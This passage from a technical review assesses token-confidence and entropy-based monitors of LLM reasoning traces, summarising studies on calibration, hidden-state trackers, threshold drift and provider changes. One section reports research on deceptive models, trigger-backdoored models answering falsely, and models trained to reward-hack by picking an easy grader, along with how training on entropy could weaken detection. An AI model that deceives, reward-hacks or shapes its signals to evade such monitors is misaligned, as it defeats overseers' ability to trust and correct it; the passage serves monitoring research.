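Here $n_b$ is the number of traces in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average predicted probability. If a monitor assigns 100 traces a probability of 0.9 and 70 are correct, the gap between $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ in that bin is 0.2.

Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. If a model gets 90% of problems right, a monitor that gives every trace a 0.9 probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Squaring every probability can ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC, because the order stays the same.

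Calibration also depends on how common failures are. If a monitor calibrated on a benchmark where half the traces fail gives a trace an 80% chance of failure, the evidence from that trace favours failure by four to one. On a task where 5% of traces fail, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × 5/95, or a probability of only about 17%. The operator would have to correct for the new failure rate before trusting the monitor's estimate.

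### Monitors that track a hidden state

*Reasoning as a Dynamical System* (Abbas, 2026) comes closest to a live phase monitor. It uses a switching linear dynamical system with three states, called normal, insight and backtrack. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the current state. At each new step, the filter updates every guess and gives more weight to those that predicted the step's score well.

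On GSM8K, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.850 for telling right answers from wrong ones, comparable to strong simpler methods. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111, against 0.305 for a plain average of the step scores and 0.311 for a moving average. On average, it reached a verdict 12% of steps early without losing accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, it was again competitive at ranking answers and much better calibrated.

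The input, however, consists of step scores from a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge each reasoning step, rather than token confidence. The monitor therefore depends on a model that reads the text. The results also concern the final answer, so they don't show that the "backtrack" state coincides with backtracking. A step's score could fall just as easily because the model made an error as because it changed course. The calibration advantage may also be easy to match. An average of step scores isn't designed to be a probability, but fitting a simple curve from score to observed accuracy could calibrate it without changing the ranking.

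*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (Saravanakumar, Wesenie et al., 2026) uses a hidden Markov model whose state is whether each step is correct. An early error lowers the probability that later steps are correct, even where the reasoning model looks certain. The method uses these probabilities to decide when the model should reflect. It reduced expected calibration error by 76% compared with the best simple rule on MATH and GSM8K, and raised accuracy by 14.7 points with twice as many tokens, though some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra tokens.

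Its states have a clear meaning, but they aren't phases, since a correct plan and a correct calculation share a state. The forward–backward algorithm also uses later steps to infer the states of earlier ones. A live monitor wouldn't have those later steps yet, so it could run only the forward half.

A more informative experiment for confidence signals keeps the tracker fixed and changes its input. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) ran a hidden Markov model with a high-reliability and a low-reliability state over partial traces. One version took a single score as input, such as entropy or a verifier's probability, and another used word markers, such as "wait", "mistake" and "double-check". They compared the tracker's AUROC with that of the best of several simple baselines, including moving averages and a classifier that used the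 score and the trace's length so far. A stricter check added a classifier that also used the word markers.

| Model and problems | Score alone | Word markers | Word markers, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, hardest MATH-500 problems | +0.017 | +0.110 | +0.069 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | −0.007 | +0.056 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek 14B, RIMO-N | −0.043 | +0.030 | +0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B, RIMO-N | −0.065 | +0.045 | +0.021 |
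| DeepSeek 14B, AIME 2025 | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.029 |
| Qwen3-14B, hardest MATH-500 problems | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 |

In eight of the nine settings in the main comparison, the tracker with a single score ranked traces worse than the best baseline, but it gave more accurate probabilities than a moving average in all nine. Adding a hidden state to a score therefore seems to help with calibration more than with finding bad traces. The clearest ranking gains came from reading words or internal activations.

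Even the gains from words on RIMO-N depend on choosing the best variant of the tracker. When Song and colleagues compared one fixed variant with the stricter classifier, the variant's AUROC was 0.10 lower for DeepSeek and 0.08 lower for Qwen3, although the Qwen3 difference could be due to chance.

The signal is also weak early in the trace, and a monitor that waits until the end can't save any tokens. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, a tracker that combined both inputs had an AUROC of 0.59 after a quarter of the trace, 0.73 after three quarters and 0.79 at the end.

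With thresholds set to catch most bad traces, the word-based trackers could save about half the tokens that models used on wrong RIMO-N traces, but they also flagged 45% to 51% of the correct ones. That may be tolerable when an operator is choosing among attempts at a hard problem. About 47% of DeepSeek's RIMO-N traces were wrong, so if a monitor caught all of them and flagged 48% of the correct ones, 65% of its alarms would be correct. If 1% of traces were bad, only 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Song and colleagues warn against using the scores as a standalone safety gate.

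### Does token confidence reveal misconduct?

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on deception. The researchers gave open models scenarios with conflicting incentives from the DeceptionBench and MASK benchmarks, without asking for false answers. A language model then read the reasoning and answer in each response and flagged the deceptive ones. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the sampled tokens in each response and also asked the tested model how likely its own answer was to be true.

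| AUROC for deception | Token probability | Model's reported belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |

Asking the model worked better in all four cases and doesn't require log-probabilities. For a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, token probability scored higher on DeceptionBench (0.754 against 0.600), but that comparison includes only about 30 deceptive responses.

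Deception also doesn't move token entropy in a consistent direction. In a separate test with ethical dilemmas, Asad and colleagues told models to give false answers. GPT-OSS's average entropy rose from 0.76 nats to between 0.92 and 0.99, while Qwen's fell from 1.11 to between 0.98 and 1.05. An alarm that treats high entropy as suspicious would therefore be less likely to flag Qwen when it was being deceptive.

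Some false answers are also as confident as true ones. The same researchers tested models that others had trained to answer yes/no questions falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. In five of six combinations of model and trigger, token probability separated false answers from correct ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98. In the sixth, token probability did no better than chance (0.45), and the model's reported belief didn't help. Asad and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving in which detectors based on log-probabilities did substantially worse when moved from models told to lie to models trained to lie.

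These tests average over the whole response, so they could miss a short deceptive passage. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, use a little more of the time series. They fine-tuned models on varying proportions of reward-hacking examples and placed them in a text-based household game with added loopholes, such as choosing an easy grader. The models reason before each action, and Wilhelm and Kao used the entropy of that reasoning to predict whether the next action would be bad. They measured the average entropy, the last value, the average over the final fifth, the change from start to end, and the slope at the end.

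For Qwen, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.601. The 20% of steps it ranked riskiest contained 26% of the bad actions, compared with 20% for a random selection of the same size and 38% for a perfect ranking. A reviewer could therefore expect only a little help from it.

Explicit exploits of the loopholes were much rarer, at 184 of 7,322 steps, or 2.5%. A score based on internal activations had an AUROC of 0.769 for these, and the fifth of steps it ranked riskiest contained 68% of them. If a monitor flagged that fifth, only about 125 of the 1,464 flagged steps would be exploits, so more than 90% of the alarms would be false. Adding entropy to the score lowered the AUROC to 0.744 and the share of exploits caught to 61%, although it improved the ranking's average precision.

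Average entropy was also the same, 0.465, for two versions of Qwen that behaved very differently. The one trained on an equal mix of benign and reward-hacking examples chose the easy grader at 22.5% of steps, and the one trained only on reward-hacking examples did so at 1.0%. Wilhelm and Kao found that patterns before a risky action varied by model and by how much reasoning the model was allowed, so a rule learned in one setting may not work in another.

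The evidence is better for detecting hallucinations, but it comes from answers to factual questions, not phases of a trace. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average and maximum token entropy into a score. Across eight benchmarks and ten models, it performed best among methods that need only one response and no access to the model's internals. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* reports strong results using only ten log-probabilities per token.

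Long reasoning may make monitoring harder. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) tested detectors on Qwen3-8B's activations and found that including the reasoning sometimes obscured the signal. It also describes how one unsupported step can lead to a confident wrong answer. A confidence series would look normal at the end of such a trace.

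Signals chosen to detect the misconduct itself look more promising. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning effort the model needs and uses this to detect reward hacking that the trace doesn't mention. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies a classifier to the activations at every token and predicts later behaviour from the volatility, trend and final level of the resulting series. A confidence monitor could use the same time-series features, but its series would measure uncertainty about words.

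### What moves the signal under a fixed threshold

An engineer usually sets a threshold on old traces and applies it to new ones. Suppose the scores of good traces follow a normal distribution and the threshold falsely flags 5% of them. If a new model or task raises their average score by a quarter of a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 8%, and the 495 false alarms in the earlier example become about 810. A shift of half a standard deviation produces about 1,250. Easier problems or a different sampling temperature can cause such a shift.

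The provider can also change the model without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, and recorded the log-probabilities of the first output token. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, though the rate varied widely between providers. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. When the researchers asked for details, two providers declined to share them and two others didn't reply.

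The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning in models the researchers ran themselves, so a change it detects may be too small to affect a monitor. But it costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so it is a cheap way to learn that a threshold may need resetting. Chauvin and colleagues also found that log-probabilities vary between identical requests because of other traffic on the server and differences in hardware. Recomputing the series for the same text could therefore move a boundary.

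Many operators can't compute token confidence because their provider doesn't return log-probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) returned them. Those endpoints returned between 5 and 20 per token, depending on the provider. Averaging over 20 candidates includes less likely tokens than averaging over 5, so it gives a higher token confidence for the same distribution. A threshold set with one provider could therefore fail with another, even if both served the same model.

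Training can change the signal too, especially when it rewards an entropy pattern. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, wanted shorter traces, and found that responses with higher entropy tend to be longer. For a right answer with base score $s$, their reward is

$$r=\min\bigl(1,\;s-\max(0,\;\bar H_{\text{think}}-\alpha\,\bar H_{\text{answer}})\bigr),$$

where $\bar H_{\text{think}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{answer}}$ are the average token entropies of the thinking and the written answer. The method made responses 37.8% to 59.4% shorter in three models, with average accuracy falling by less than one point. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so the penalty disappears once the thinking has no more entropy than the answer. The training therefore pushes the model to remove the difference that a detector could use to find the end of the thinking.

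*ETR* rewards falling entropy rather than low entropy. It keeps a running trend that starts at zero, $S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+(H_{t-1}-H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$ and $\gamma=0.9$. A right answer earns a bonus proportional to the sum of all the $S_t$. If entropy rises by $h$ at step $t$ of a $T$-step trace and falls back at the next step, the sum drops by $h\gamma^{T-t}$. In a trace of 20 steps, a brief rise at step 5 lowers the sum by $0.21h$, and one at step 18 lowers it by $0.81h$. The reward therefore discourages brief rises most near the end of a trace, where a model would usually check its final result. Training with this reward shortened the traces of a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 67%.

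Both rewards apply the entropy term only to correct answers. But the model writes its trace before anyone grades the answer, so it could learn to produce low or falling entropy in wrong traces too. Zhao's rule, which treats steadily falling answer entropy as a good sign, might then become less informative. However, the rewards shape token entropy, so their effect on answer entropy is less certain.

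### Checks before use

An engineer should first refit the segmentation from different random starting points and compare the results. If the boundary F1 between two fits to the same traces is only 0.6, the segments depend too much on chance to be reliable input for a monitor. The boundaries should also remain stable when the engineer moderately changes the penalty, the number of states or the smoothing window, or requests the same text's log-probabilities again.

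Resampling tests whether the result depends on a few problems. The engineer should resample whole problems rather than individual traces, because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. Song and colleagues put all attempts at a problem together in either the training set or the test set, and repeat the split 20 to 50 times. In their stricter check, word markers gave a gain in 98% of splits on the hardest MATH-500 problems, but in only 76% for Qwen3-14B on RIMO-N.

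A useful control is to run the segmentation method on copies of the traces that have the same spectrum but scrambled timing. If it finds as many segments in the copies as in the real traces, it may only be dividing up slow drift.

The segmentation also has to improve predictions beyond those from simpler signals. Trace length can account for much of a confidence score's apparent value, so the engineer should first predict the outcome from length and a word list, then add the segments and test both versions on new problems. The stricter classifier that Song and colleagues used is a good template for the version without segments. It includes the latest score, moving averages, length, the frequency of each word marker and how often the markers change. If adding the segments doesn't improve the predictions, the operator can leave them out.

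Finally, the engineer needs error rates from the traffic the monitor will watch. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.8% takes about 375 good traces with no false alarms. The catch rate is harder to establish because bad traces are rare. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 bad traces, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Prompting a model to misbehave would supply more examples, but detectors that work on lies a model was prompted to tell can fail on lies it was trained to tell, so the test set needs both kinds.
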